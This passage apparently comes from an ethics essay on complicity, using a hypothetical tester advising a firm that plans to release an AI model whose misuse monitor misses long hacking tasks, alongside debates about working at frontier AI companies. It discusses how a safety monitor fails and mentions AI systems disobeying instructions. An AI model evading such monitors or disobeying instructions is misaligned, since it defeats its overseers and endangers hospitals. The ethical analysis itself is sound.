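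In the book's own words the formula is simply that blame is a "function of" the four factors. Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives it in algebra:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness of the main wrong, CF the contribution factor and SP shared purpose. If a reckless release has a BF of 10, and Pell is fully responsible (RF = 1), makes a contribution of 0.3 and shares none of Dunmore's purpose (SP = 0), her CB is 1 × 10 × 0.3, or 3. If she also shared Dunmore's purpose, with an SP of 2, her CB would be 5. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an RF of 0, so his CB is 0 however much he helps.

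Under the formula, shared purpose adds to an accomplice's blame, so an accomplice who doesn't share the purpose avoids only that extra blame. The argument is that she knows what her help is for. If you give Sam a match knowing that he will use it to kill someone, you may have intended only to hand over a match. Lepora and Goodin say that his intentions "bleed into your own", because you chose to supply the means knowing his purpose. You are less to blame than someone who wanted the death, but you are still to blame.

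The arithmetic deserves limited weight because badness has no units and, in Reagle's version, the term for shared purpose does not depend on how bad the wrong is. Sharing a shoplifter's aim would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for purpose already allows for the difference. A review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but still useful to people facing a real choice. That seems right, and the framework works best as a list of things to check.

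People also disagree about how much less an accomplice's wrong should count than the main one. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* considers doctors who prescribe testosterone to men with a history of sexual offences. The common understanding of medical morality appears to give less weight to complicity in some cases, but the article expresses doubt that the difference is as large as this suggests.

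### The soldier's question

Lepora and Goodin begin their book with an encounter Lepora had in a very poor country, during a war in which rape was a military strategy. After she finished a medical information session, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when raping, and she said yes.

Lepora had no doubt that the man had a duty not to rape anyone. But if he was going to do it, the woman would be better off if she didn't also get an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. Lepora wondered afterwards whether she should have refused to answer, or lied about how well condoms work in the hope of putting him off.

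This case lacks complications found in most cases of advising wrongdoers. Nobody was paying her, she shared none of the soldier's aims, the main wrong was beyond dispute, and she meant the advice to reduce harm. She also spoke voluntarily and knew that rape was wrong. It remains uncertain whether her answer contributed to a rape at all.

Lepora's answer would have contributed to a rape if it made one more likely or easier to commit. Condoms protect the man too, so a soldier who was afraid of infection might have held back without them. He might also have heard a doctor's calm answer as permission. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (2026) describes the philosopher Gregory Mellema's distinction between enabling a harm by supplying a key ingredient, facilitating it by making it more likely, and condoning it by endorsing it. Lepora did not supply an ingredient, but she may have facilitated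 a rape if her answer removed the soldier's fear. She could avoid condoning it by telling him plainly not to rape.

If she did contribute, she bears some blame under the formula, because the wrong was terrible and she was responsible for her answer, though her contribution was probably small and she shared no purpose with him. Lepora and Goodin call complicity wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it, so her share of the blame does not show that she should have answered differently. Her answer was right if it was much more likely to spare a woman further injury than to encourage a rape.

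Even if the act was right, calling it complicit can be useful, because a doctor who believes she has contributed to something terrible has a reason to reduce her contribution, for example by adding a warning or trying to protect the women nearby. If she thought her good intentions had cleared her completely, she might give only the medical answer.

Lepora and Goodin reach a similar view about the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The forces responsible for the genocide controlled the camps and used the refugees as human shields, so aid agencies could hardly feed anyone without helping those forces. At the UN refugee agency's request, militia leaders even drew up the lists of food recipients, which made the food easy to steal. Lepora and Goodin think medical and logistical help was justified at the height of a cholera epidemic, although the agencies knew it strengthened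 the militias. They also think agencies should refuse when their complicity would do more harm than their aid does good.

Pell is easier to defend than Lepora in one respect. A condom reduces the harm of a rape, but the act is still rape. Some other acts may be wrong only because of the harm or danger they create. Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino argue that needle exchanges and supervised injection sites are not complicit in drug use even if drug use is immoral, at least if the resulting harm is what makes it immoral. Similarly, if releasing Dunmore's model is wrong only because of the risk to hospitals, a complete repair of the monitor could make the release permissible, though Pell's advice has that effect only if Dunmore follows it.

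### Knowledge and purpose in court

Criminal law has not settled whether an accomplice must want the crime or only know about it. Lepora and Goodin report that the American Law Institute considered the question very much open when it drafted the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law in the United States. The finished code generally requires purpose.

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that arranged sales of Zyklon B. The gas had a legitimate use in killing lice and other vermin, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. According to the official report, *The Zyklon B Case*, prosecutors charged the men with supplying the gas for killing interned Allied nationals "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The court's test was whether the men knew about this use, so prosecutors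 did not have to prove that any of them wanted those deaths.

Bruno Tesch owned the firm. His lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, and that Tesch knew nothing of the killings. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described suggesting to army officers that they kill Jews with prussic acid in a closed space, as his firm killed vermin, and offering to train SS men to do it. Tesch denied this. If Sehm was telling the truth, Tesch had advised the killers on their method and helped plan the killings. His conviction is therefore a poor test of whether knowledge alone makes a supplier complicit.

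The case of Karl Weinbacher, the second-in-command, is more informative. The prosecution had no direct evidence that he knew how the SS used the gas, so it relied on his position. He ran the firm for up to 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, could read the books and travel reports, and earned a commission on profits. Prosecutors asked the court to infer that he must have noticed the large deliveries to Auschwitz and understood what they were for. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

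The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician. Tesch calls him the firm's "biological adviser" in a statement held by The National Archives. The judge advocate, who advised the court on law, asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, no knowledge of its use could make him guilty. Drosihn also denied knowing about the killings. The report gives no reasons for the verdict, so it is unclear which point persuaded the court.

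Technical advisers should be careful about taking comfort from the acquittal, because the charge was about supplying gas, which was not Drosihn's job. He told the court that he had never instructed the SS, but according to an exhibition by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), he had given courses for the SS and the army. If prosecutors had charged him with giving expert instruction to killers, his lack of influence over sales would have been no defence, because an adviser controls her own advice even if she has no control over the client's decision.

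The judge advocate's test also relies on one of the assumptions that Kutz rejects. Kutz would hold a technician accountable for knowingly doing his part in the firm's supply of the gas, even if he could not have stopped a single delivery. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether anything he did might have contributed to the wrongdoing. Both accounts could therefore find him complicit where the judge advocate's test would not.

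Lawyers still argue about the role of purpose in complicity. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, refers to helping "for the purpose of" facilitating a crime. This wording could protect arms dealers, who may know what their customers will do without wanting them to do it. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* discusses a reading that would require only knowledge that a group intends to commit the crime.

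A drawback of a test of knowledge is that it can expose aid workers to prosecution. In *Virtuous accomplices in international criminal law*, Jackson discusses the exceptional cases in which knowingly contributing to others' crimes is the right thing to do. He compares the criminal law of Germany with that of England and Wales, and recommends a defence of necessity. A court could then accept that an aid worker had helped a criminal but was justified in doing so, which is close to what Lepora and Goodin think morality requires.

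### If the release is reckless, and if it is permissible

The soldier and the SS were plainly doing wrong, but it is much less clear that Dunmore is. Some people believe companies have no right to build ever more capable AI systems, because everyone else bears the danger. Others think the work is permissible, or even valuable, if the developer takes reasonable care. This disagreement matters because nobody can be complicit in an act that is not wrong, however much they contribute to it.

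It also matters whether people object to Dunmore's building the model at all, to its releasing the model with a half-repaired monitor, or to what thieves later do with it. According to Reagle's summary, someone can have different roles in different harms. A gang member who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is a full party to the conspiracy but not to the robbery.

Suppose the release is reckless. Dunmore's managers know the repair is incomplete and could finish it in another six weeks, but they release the model anyway to beat their rival. Hospitals bear most of the risk and have no say in it. The wrong is imposing that risk, so Dunmore commits it on the day of release, even if no thief ever appears.

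Pell's responsibility depends on what she knew when she gave each piece of help. If she listed a full repair before the managers decided to shorten it, and had no reason to expect that decision, she is not responsible for their recklessness. But she did know about the deadline, so she had reason to ask. Once she learns of the decision, any further help she gives with the release is knowing help.

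Some of that help would be much worse than the rest. If Pell certifies the partial repair as sufficient, her contribution is central and close to the release, and she has helped to write the plan. Helping the model with long tasks would make the wrong worse, because long attacks are the ones the monitor misses. Continuing to repair the monitor might help the managers defend their decision, but it also reduces the danger that makes the decision wrong. If the release is going ahead anyway, she could reasonably continue with the repair and refuse the work on long tasks.

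Now suppose the release is permissible. Dunmore finishes the repair, the model gives thieves little they could not get from existing tools, and hospitals can use it to defend their networks. Pell might have contributed just as much to this release as to the reckless one. But the badness of the main act is now zero, so she is not complicit in it, even if a thief gets past the monitor a year later. She could still be to blame for careless testing, but that would be her own wrong and would have little to do with Dunmore's decision.

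Pell behaves the same way in both versions until she learns that the repair is incomplete. To determine whether she is complicit, she therefore has to look beyond her motives and find out whether Dunmore will finish the repair, who will bear the remaining risk, and what those people get in return.

Sometimes an adviser will know all this and informed people will still disagree about whether the release is wrong. Lepora and Goodin's condition is that she knew or should have known. If she has studied the arguments carefully and concluded that the release is permissible, she may be mistaken, but it would be hard to call her ignorance culpable. An adviser who believes the release is wrong does not have this excuse, because if she is right, she knew. So when Pell says she has always objected to Dunmore's race, she shows that she does not share its purpose, but she also makes it harder to claim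 that she saw nothing wrong.

### Misuse by customers

Robbing a hospital is wrong even if releasing the model was not, so Pell might be complicit in the theft without being complicit in the release. She never meant to help thieves and does not know who they are, but she can foresee that there will be some.

Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that people who develop AI systems for civilian purposes are responsible for uses they could reasonably foresee, including uses in war. They imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, you are not to blame for a death. But someone who throws a rock at a person's head is still to blame if he refuses to think about where it will land. One of the paper's real examples is a language model from EleutherAI, which the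 defence contractor Palantir adapted for an automated battlefield assistant. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that the model's developers had designed it for war.

They add that precautions can reduce this responsibility, or perhaps remove it. They recommend testing what a system can do from several perspectives, putting digital watermarks in the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and monitoring and reporting conflict-related use. Pell does this kind of work for Dunmore when she measures hacking ability and examines the monitor. Dunmore should not get credit for commissioning those precautions if it ignores her findings.

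By this test, almost everyone who works on general-purpose AI has some responsibility for its misuse, since almost any such system could be useful in a conflict. That is a good reason to expect them all to take precautions, but a weaker reason to call each of them complicit in every crime committed with AI. A hammer manufacturer also knows that a few customers will use a hammer to attack someone, and we do not usually consider the manufacturer an accomplice.

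The thieves' free choice does not by itself excuse Pell, just as Dunmore's did not, but Lepora and Goodin give distance some weight because each later choice makes the wrong less certain. Distance excuses Pell less when a product has many users. If Dunmore has a million customers and one in 100,000 tries to rob a hospital, Dunmore should expect ten attempts. A monitor that misses three in ten would let three through, and one that misses one in ten would let one through. Some theft is therefore likely under either monitor, even though any particular customer is very unlikely to be a thief.

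These figures also show why foreseeing misuse does not make all of Pell's work suspect. Improving the monitor would prevent two of the three expected thefts. Her work on long tasks could raise the number of thefts again by making the model more useful to thieves, so she should compare the two effects before agreeing to do both kinds of work.

Her position changes if she learns about a particular thief. Suppose she notices that one account keeps sending harmless-looking requests that together map a hospital's network, and Dunmore keeps the customer because it pays well. If she then helps that customer's tasks run more reliably, she knows what she is contributing to, so she would be complicit in the theft even if Dunmore had been right to release the model.

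## Whether to advise at all: replacement, integrity and the lesser evil

Pell could avoid complicity in Dunmore's release by turning the job down. Suppose Dunmore's manager tells her that if she does, he will hire Tait, a cheap, quick tester who seldom finds much. Dunmore would then release the model on the same day with a worse monitor, which would put hospitals in more danger, so Pell's refusal would apparently help only Pell.

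### "If I refuse, someone worse will do it"

The manager's argument has four premises.

1. If Pell refuses, someone else will do the work.
2. The result will be worse if that person does it.
3. Her choice has no other effects that outweigh this difference.
4. She should do whatever has the best results.

If all four are true, she should take the job. But people who use the argument tend to assert only that someone else will do the work.

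*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, questions the claim that one more employee makes no difference to an AI company because so many people apply. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so whoever joins probably increases the amount of work that gets done. The person who gets the offer is also likely to be better at the job than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful.

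Whether Tait would produce a worse result than Pell therefore depends on the task. Pell would find the monitor's blind spot and Tait would probably miss it, so Pell's skill is a reason to accept that task, but it counts against her helping the model with long tasks. Her help would save Dunmore's engineers three months of work on the model's forgetfulness. If Tait's would save them two, Pell's acceptance brings the capability forward by only one month. Being replaceable reduces Pell's uplift, but would eliminate it only if Tait were just as good.

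### George the chemist

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued against judging such a choice by its results alone. In his *Against Utilitarianism*, a chemist called George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the job will still exist if George refuses, and that the next candidate would pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

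A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good or harm they produce, would tell George to accept. Williams described the case in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973), a debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. He thought many readers would wonder whether that answer could be right.

Williams's main target was what he called negative responsibility. If George refuses, knowing that the outcome will be worse, then under utilitarianism he is responsible for that outcome, even though another chemist brings it about. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves.

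Williams explained the difference with a second case. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the others if a visitor called Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Jim could prevent the deaths of the other nineteen, but Williams denied that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, and said the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

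Dunmore's manager is in the captain's position. He tells Pell what will happen if she refuses, but he is also the one who will decide it. He could delay the release or find a better tester than Tait. Pell should take his prediction seriously without accepting that her refusal would make her responsible for his next decision.

Williams thought consequences mattered. He said it would be hard to imagine anyone accepting "none of my business" as an adequate answer from Jim, and he allowed that shooting the captive might be right, though not obviously so. He wanted to protect integrity, which he understood as a connection between a person's deepest commitments and their actions. George's opposition to chemical warfare is one of his commitments. If he must drop it whenever a more enthusiastic chemist is available, other people's plans determine what he does with his life.

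### Glover's weapons scientist

Jonathan Glover, also an English philosopher, was more sympathetic to judging acts by their results. His essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" appeared in 1975 and later in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. It begins with a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to develop chemical and biological weapons, but joins the research because somebody else would do it anyway. Glover noticed that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since someone else can always fill those jobs too.

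He thought the scientist had usually left out important side effects:

- The scientist could look for more useful research. The replacement, who cares less about being useful, probably would not.
- If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he may do a little to discredit it, whereas a disappointed applicant will only complain about the job market.
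- Refusing leaves him free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job meaning to work slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

Some of these effects can grow through the spirals Glover described, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. One tester's refusal to work on an unfinished monitor may change nothing by itself, but if it encourages other testers to refuse, Dunmore may eventually have trouble finding anyone, and the manager's claim that someone else will do the work will no longer be true.

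Glover separated all this from the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl, which holds 100 beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover answered that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. So an engineer who brings a dangerous model forward by an hour can't dismiss that hour as harmless. This doesn't answer the manager, though, because he claims that someone else would make the same contribution in his place.

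Glover also admitted that side effects would not always rule out taking the job. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has no prospect of other work, the results may favour taking it, and someone who judges only by results then has to accept that conclusion. One danger is that many people will wrongly think they are in this position. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, describes the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. An adviser should be suspicious of the argument if it always favours the job she already wanted.

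### Integrity and clean hands

Glover named the "Solzhenitsyn principle" after a view in the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture: the lie may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not through me. He worried that people who follow it keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. If Jim refuses to shoot because of an article he has read about integrity, nineteen more people die for the sake of his character. Glover could still admire a man who could not bring himself to shoot, but admiring someone's character does not commit us to thinking that he made the right choice.

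Glover's criticism is fair to some refusals but not others. Someone who wants clean hands is concerned with whether she took part, while someone with integrity acts on her commitment. If that commitment is to other people's safety, she has to care what happens to them after she refuses. George would be keeping his hands clean if he turned the job down and never thought about chemical weapons again, but showing integrity if he also spoke against the research at some personal sacrifice.

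Pell can apply this test to her own refusal. If she discovers the monitor's blind spot in her first week and leaves without explaining it, she avoids complicity but does nothing to make the hospitals safer. If she refuses only the work on long tasks, explains the blind spot and puts her reasons in writing, she has acted on the concern that made her hesitate. Integrity can also require an adviser to accept complicity, as Lepora did when she gave the soldier a truthful answer because she cared what happened to the woman.

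### Whether to work at a frontier company

People who worry about AI argue about a larger version of Pell's choice: whether to work at one of the frontier companies, which train the most capable systems. Joe Rogero wrote in 2025 that software engineers often ask him this question and that he always answers "No". He thinks the companies' main product is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none is on course to make them safe. He accepts that a safety researcher can probably avoid working directly on capabilities, but he objects that most safety work inside these companies enables or excuses further scaling (building larger and more powerful models) while leaving the hard problems unsolved.

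Rogero divides the "better me than someone else" argument into three assumptions: that the newcomer is no better than another engineer at advancing capabilities, is better at improving safety, and has no more useful work to do elsewhere. He replies that he would not want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He also thinks policy work offers better opportunities than people assume.

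Another reason people give for joining is that insiders could raise the alarm. Rogero doubts that new staff would see the most sensitive information. A whistleblower can also usually raise the alarm only once, because the company will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. She may therefore wait for perfect evidence until it is too late.

Rogero's "No" does not apply to everyone who advises a developer. He suggests METR and Redwood Research, among other places, as alternatives, and both test and criticise the companies' systems from outside. So he could object to Pell joining Dunmore's staff without objecting to her testing its monitor.

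Remmelt Ellen goes further on safety research inside the companies. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen gives four reasons for expecting it to do harm at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic:

- Engineers keep making models larger and connecting them to more of the world, and safety researchers cannot catch up with the resulting complexity.
- Techniques for inspecting and controlling models also help to turn them into products, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
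- Competition changes what a company wants, and managers can reassign a researcher to work she never agreed to do. Long hours among well-paid colleagues also damage her judgement.
- A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers.

If researchers can't catch up, their work may be futile, but that alone doesn't make it harmful. The harm comes from the products, the reassignments and the improved reputation. Ellen's evidence for reassignment is thin. It includes a second-hand report, which Ellen could not confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some time on the company's Gemini model.

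In the comments on Ellen's post, one reader defended the replacement argument, which holds that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the company will still use the work to look responsible. The reader added that people in an organisation tend to adopt each other's beliefs, so a persuasive employee who takes the danger seriously can change colleagues' minds. On that basis, the reader thought even jobs building more capable systems were probably worth taking.

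Someone else asked Ellen why it would be worse for these jobs to go to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, than to other people. Ellen answered that it can be too narrow to treat this only as one person's decision. If career advisers and other organisations jointly stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would see that it might need to restrict the companies' work. This is close to one of Glover's spirals, and it's the best answer to the claim that someone worse will take the job. But if only a few of the most careful people refuse and no spiral starts, the companies keep hiring and lose some of their internal critics.

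80,000 Hours answers "it's complicated" in its guide, last substantially updated in August 2024. It recommends considering roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research, information security and designing rules for releasing models. It advises against most other roles, including sales, fundraising and building more powerful models, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to want it to succeed in general. It thinks that securing a powerful system is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that working in that company's communications department is harmful.

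This fits the four requests Dunmore made to Pell better than a single answer would, because they differ in the same way. But a safety researcher has to be able to keep the role she accepted. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other ones, which somewhat supports Ellen's worry about reassignment. 80,000 Hours also discloses in the guide that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

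### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. His defence of the move is unusual because he agrees with much of what critics of AI companies say. He puts the chance that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He believes that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

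Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure than he would like. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He recognises that this comparison could mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be working elsewhere and might be doing more good there.

He does not think the answer decides whether he should join. He reasons that, by default, someone who works for an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing, so working for a harmful institution will usually be harmful. But a particular job can prevent more harm than it adds. Suppose the average employee at Dunmore adds one expected theft a year by helping the company grow, and Pell's work on the monitor would prevent three. If she joined the staff, she would reduce expected thefts by two a year, even though Dunmore as a whole was causing more of them. If her manager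 then moved her to long tasks, she would no longer prevent those three thefts but would still add one a year.

Carlsmith concedes that much of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions for Claude will not help much. He still thinks the work is worth trying, and he expects to learn a great deal by seeing how a frontier company operates.

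Joining an AI company may be wrong even if it has good results, because some acts may be wrong despite their results, or because a person may have to choose as if setting a policy for everyone in a similar position. Carlsmith does not try to settle this in general. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows at AI companies, including Anthropic, are acting rightly.

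That intuition casts doubt on a rule that nobody may ever work at a harmful institution, but it gives less support to any particular decision to join. The researchers he has in mind are people he knows and likes, and someone can judge that they are right to be there without showing that the same justification applies to his own job. George could agree that some chemists should work in weapons laboratories, perhaps to make the laboratories safer, and still be right to refuse a job there himself.

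The replacement argument appears again when Carlsmith considers why any company should build superintelligence. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not justify the present risk, and that the only possible justification is that someone else may build it anyway. So the company's defence has the same premises as the manager's: its rivals are likely to continue, it is more careful than they are, and its participation does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit. Carlsmith lists speeding up the race among the harms Anthropic may do, but judges that the good it can do is greater.

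Critics could reply that all the companies should stop together, and that each should act as it wants the others to act. Carlsmith answers that some rivals have made clear they would continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not be part of a joint policy. He supports a coordinated halt, and thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out alone. His answer works only if the rivals would go just as fast without Anthropic. If competition from Anthropic makes them hurry, its restraint could still slow them down.

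### Equity and judgement

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. A reader objected that Carlsmith should refuse them, because someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it is judged unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Shares could distort an employee's beliefs about the danger, and could also give him a reason to prefer the company's success even when he sees the danger clearly.

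He decided to accept the shares for now and said he might give them up later. He wanted some of the money to donate and some for himself, his family, his own projects and the freedom to change careers. He pointed out that refusing the shares would not remove the problem, since an employee may also keep quiet to protect a salary.

Another Anthropic employee said he had never noticed his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company, and thought his friends, his status and his wish not to offend people were much stronger influences. He may be right, but people often fail to notice what influences them, so his not having noticed is poor evidence. And if colleagues already bias an employee towards the company, that is a reason to remove the financial bias.

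A better defence of holding shares is that it can make an employee more persuasive to colleagues. If she argues for delaying a profitable model, they can see that she would lose money too. This advantage matters less with outsiders, who cannot see those arguments and have good reason to prefer a judge with nothing at stake.

Carlsmith also worries about a rule requiring only safety staff to refuse shares. Shares are a large part of their pay, so the rule could push able researchers towards work on capabilities. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. That seems the best option, at least for anyone whose judgement could delay a release, although it would not reduce the influence of friends and colleagues.

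### Resigning and speaking out

The promise to leave if things go wrong is useful only if the person can keep it. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay, and shares that build up over several years, make some people stay longer than they think they should. Leaving can also limit what they say. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even mention that the agreements existed.

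Several senior safety staff left OpenAI that spring, complaining of a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, their team had reportedly not received the share of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they resigned. Outsiders learned something from their departure that they could not easily have learned otherwise, but fewer people remained inside to press OpenAI to keep its promise.

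Staff can sometimes influence a company without leaving it. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) reports that current OpenAI employees raised concerns publicly and privately about the company's political activities, and that OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Former employees have also gone on to influential work. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Because these examples are selected successes, they show that current and former staff can have influence, but not how often they do.

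Resignation works best when the adviser has something specific to say and people will listen. If Pell leaves because Dunmore shortened the monitor repair, she can state what she recommended and what the managers did, as far as her contract allows. If she leaves because she dislikes the AI race, Dunmore can replace her and carry on. Leaving also doesn't undo her earlier contribution or end any duty to warn others.

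### The barrier in Vietnam

In the summer of 1966, scientists from JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists who advise the US government, studied the American bombing of North Vietnam. They concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. They then proposed another way to stop soldiers and supplies moving south, a barrier of mines and electronic sensors, many of them along the trails through Laos. When the sensors detected movement, aircraft would attack with cluster bombs. The scientists estimated that the barrier would cost about $800 million a year.

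Many of them hoped that the barrier would replace the bombing of the North. The barrier would also kill people, but if the war was going to continue, it seemed a lesser evil than the bombing. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was losing faith in the bombing and took up their plan.

The military built something different. In 1967 US marines began clearing land and building strongpoints just south of the border zone between North and South Vietnam, but they never finished that part of the barrier. The air force did install the sensor system, later known as Igloo White, in Laos and ran it from a computer centre in Thailand until the early 1970s.

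The scientists' invention did not replace the bombing of the North, where American aircraft dropped more bombs in 1967 than in 1966. President Johnson restricted that bombing in the spring of 1968 and halted it in November, as he sought peace talks. The air force then sent more of its aircraft to bomb the trails in Laos, where the invention's sensors helped it find targets.

The lesser-evil argument failed here because it depended on the barrier replacing the bombing, and nothing in the arrangement required that. The scientists controlled the design, but the government decided whether to build it and what else to do. Refusing might not have reduced the bombing either, and someone else might have proposed sensors. But the scientists could not count less bombing as a benefit of the barrier unless they had good reason to expect the government to build the barrier instead of bombing.

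Their assessment of the bombing was a better contribution. It gave McNamara evidence against a policy he already doubted, and in October 1966 he recommended that the United States stop expanding the campaign. The assessment did not end the bombing, but it also did not give the air force a new way to find targets. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had helped promote the barrier, stopped working for the Pentagon in 1968 in protest at the war.

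Pell could make a similar mistake by helping with long tasks in the hope that Dunmore will repair the monitor in return. She should ask Dunmore to finish the repair first, or at least to commit to the exchange in writing. If the managers refuse, she will know that she would probably be helping with long tasks while the monitor stayed broken.

### When to start, stay or leave

The four AI writers and organisations disagree most about starting.

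| | Start if | Stay if | Leave if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogero | the employer is not trying to build human-level or superhuman AI; outside testing and policy work are good options | he gives no case for staying at a frontier company | you already work at one |
| Ellen | the job is not technical safety research inside a frontier company | no condition makes the research worthwhile, but staff who know of serious wrongdoing should take legal advice and consider exposing it | the company can use your work to advance or excuse its race |
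| 80,000 Hours | the role mainly reduces catastrophic risk, or you trust the company enough to want it to succeed | the role still has that effect, and you keep savings and friends outside the company | you conclude that the work is harmful, or the company changes your role |
| Carlsmith | the particular job does good and is permissible, even if the company may do harm | you can still speak publicly and judge the company honestly | you could do better work elsewhere, can no longer write freely, or decide that joining was a mistake |

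Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours both rely on the adviser to notice when she should leave. The job may weaken that ability, so she should write down her conditions for leaving before she starts and give them to someone who does not depend on the company. Carlsmith did part of this by publishing his views before he joined Anthropic, and by agreeing with the company that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself and got approval for writing about his work there.

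Pell has an easier choice than an employee would because she can accept some tasks and refuse others. She could measure the model's hacking ability and examine the monitor, refuse the work on long tasks, and tell Dunmore in advance that she will stop if it releases the model with a repair she has called incomplete. If the manager then hires Tait for the work on long tasks, Dunmore may get the capability a month later than if Pell had done it.

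## Whether technical advice can and should be free of values

Suppose Pell agrees to measure the model's hacking ability and examine the monitor. She has told Dunmore's managers that she dislikes their race with a rival. They reply that she should keep her opinions to herself and give them the facts.

They could mean that her moral and political views should not affect how she reaches or states her findings, which is the value-free ideal. They could also mean that she should not comment on what Dunmore is trying to achieve. An adviser can follow either rule while breaking the other. Pell could report an honest count of the networks the model broke into and then denounce the release, or she could distort the count and never mention the release.

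### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

Values affect science in some ways. Somebody has to decide that a disease is worth studying, and researchers have prejudices. Defenders of the value-free ideal answer that people choose a problem before the research begins, and that a good scientist tries to correct for prejudice. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner thought this answer had some force. He therefore looked for a value judgement that even a perfect scientist would have to make during the research, and found it in the decision to accept a hypothesis.

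1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. The seriousness of a mistake is a moral question.
6. So scientists, as scientists, make moral judgements.

A company checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs to be very sure, because a mistake could kill people. A factory checking a batch of belt buckles can accept weaker evidence. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that exploding the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

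Routine statistics involves the same judgement. If researchers test at the 5 percent level and there is no effect, one test in twenty will still appear to show one. Rudner quoted a textbook whose author admitted that the customary significance levels had no rigid theoretical justification.

"Inductive risk" is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Pell takes this risk whenever she writes something like "the model cannot break into an ordinary hospital network", because she has tested the model only on practice networks.

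Accepting Rudner's argument does not justify believing whatever one likes. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, describes the gap that always remains between evidence and theory. Later in the book, she says that within this gap values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. Pell stays within this limit if possible harm to hospitals leads her to run more tests before calling the model harmless, but not if she calls it dangerous because she wants a delay.

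### When to warn

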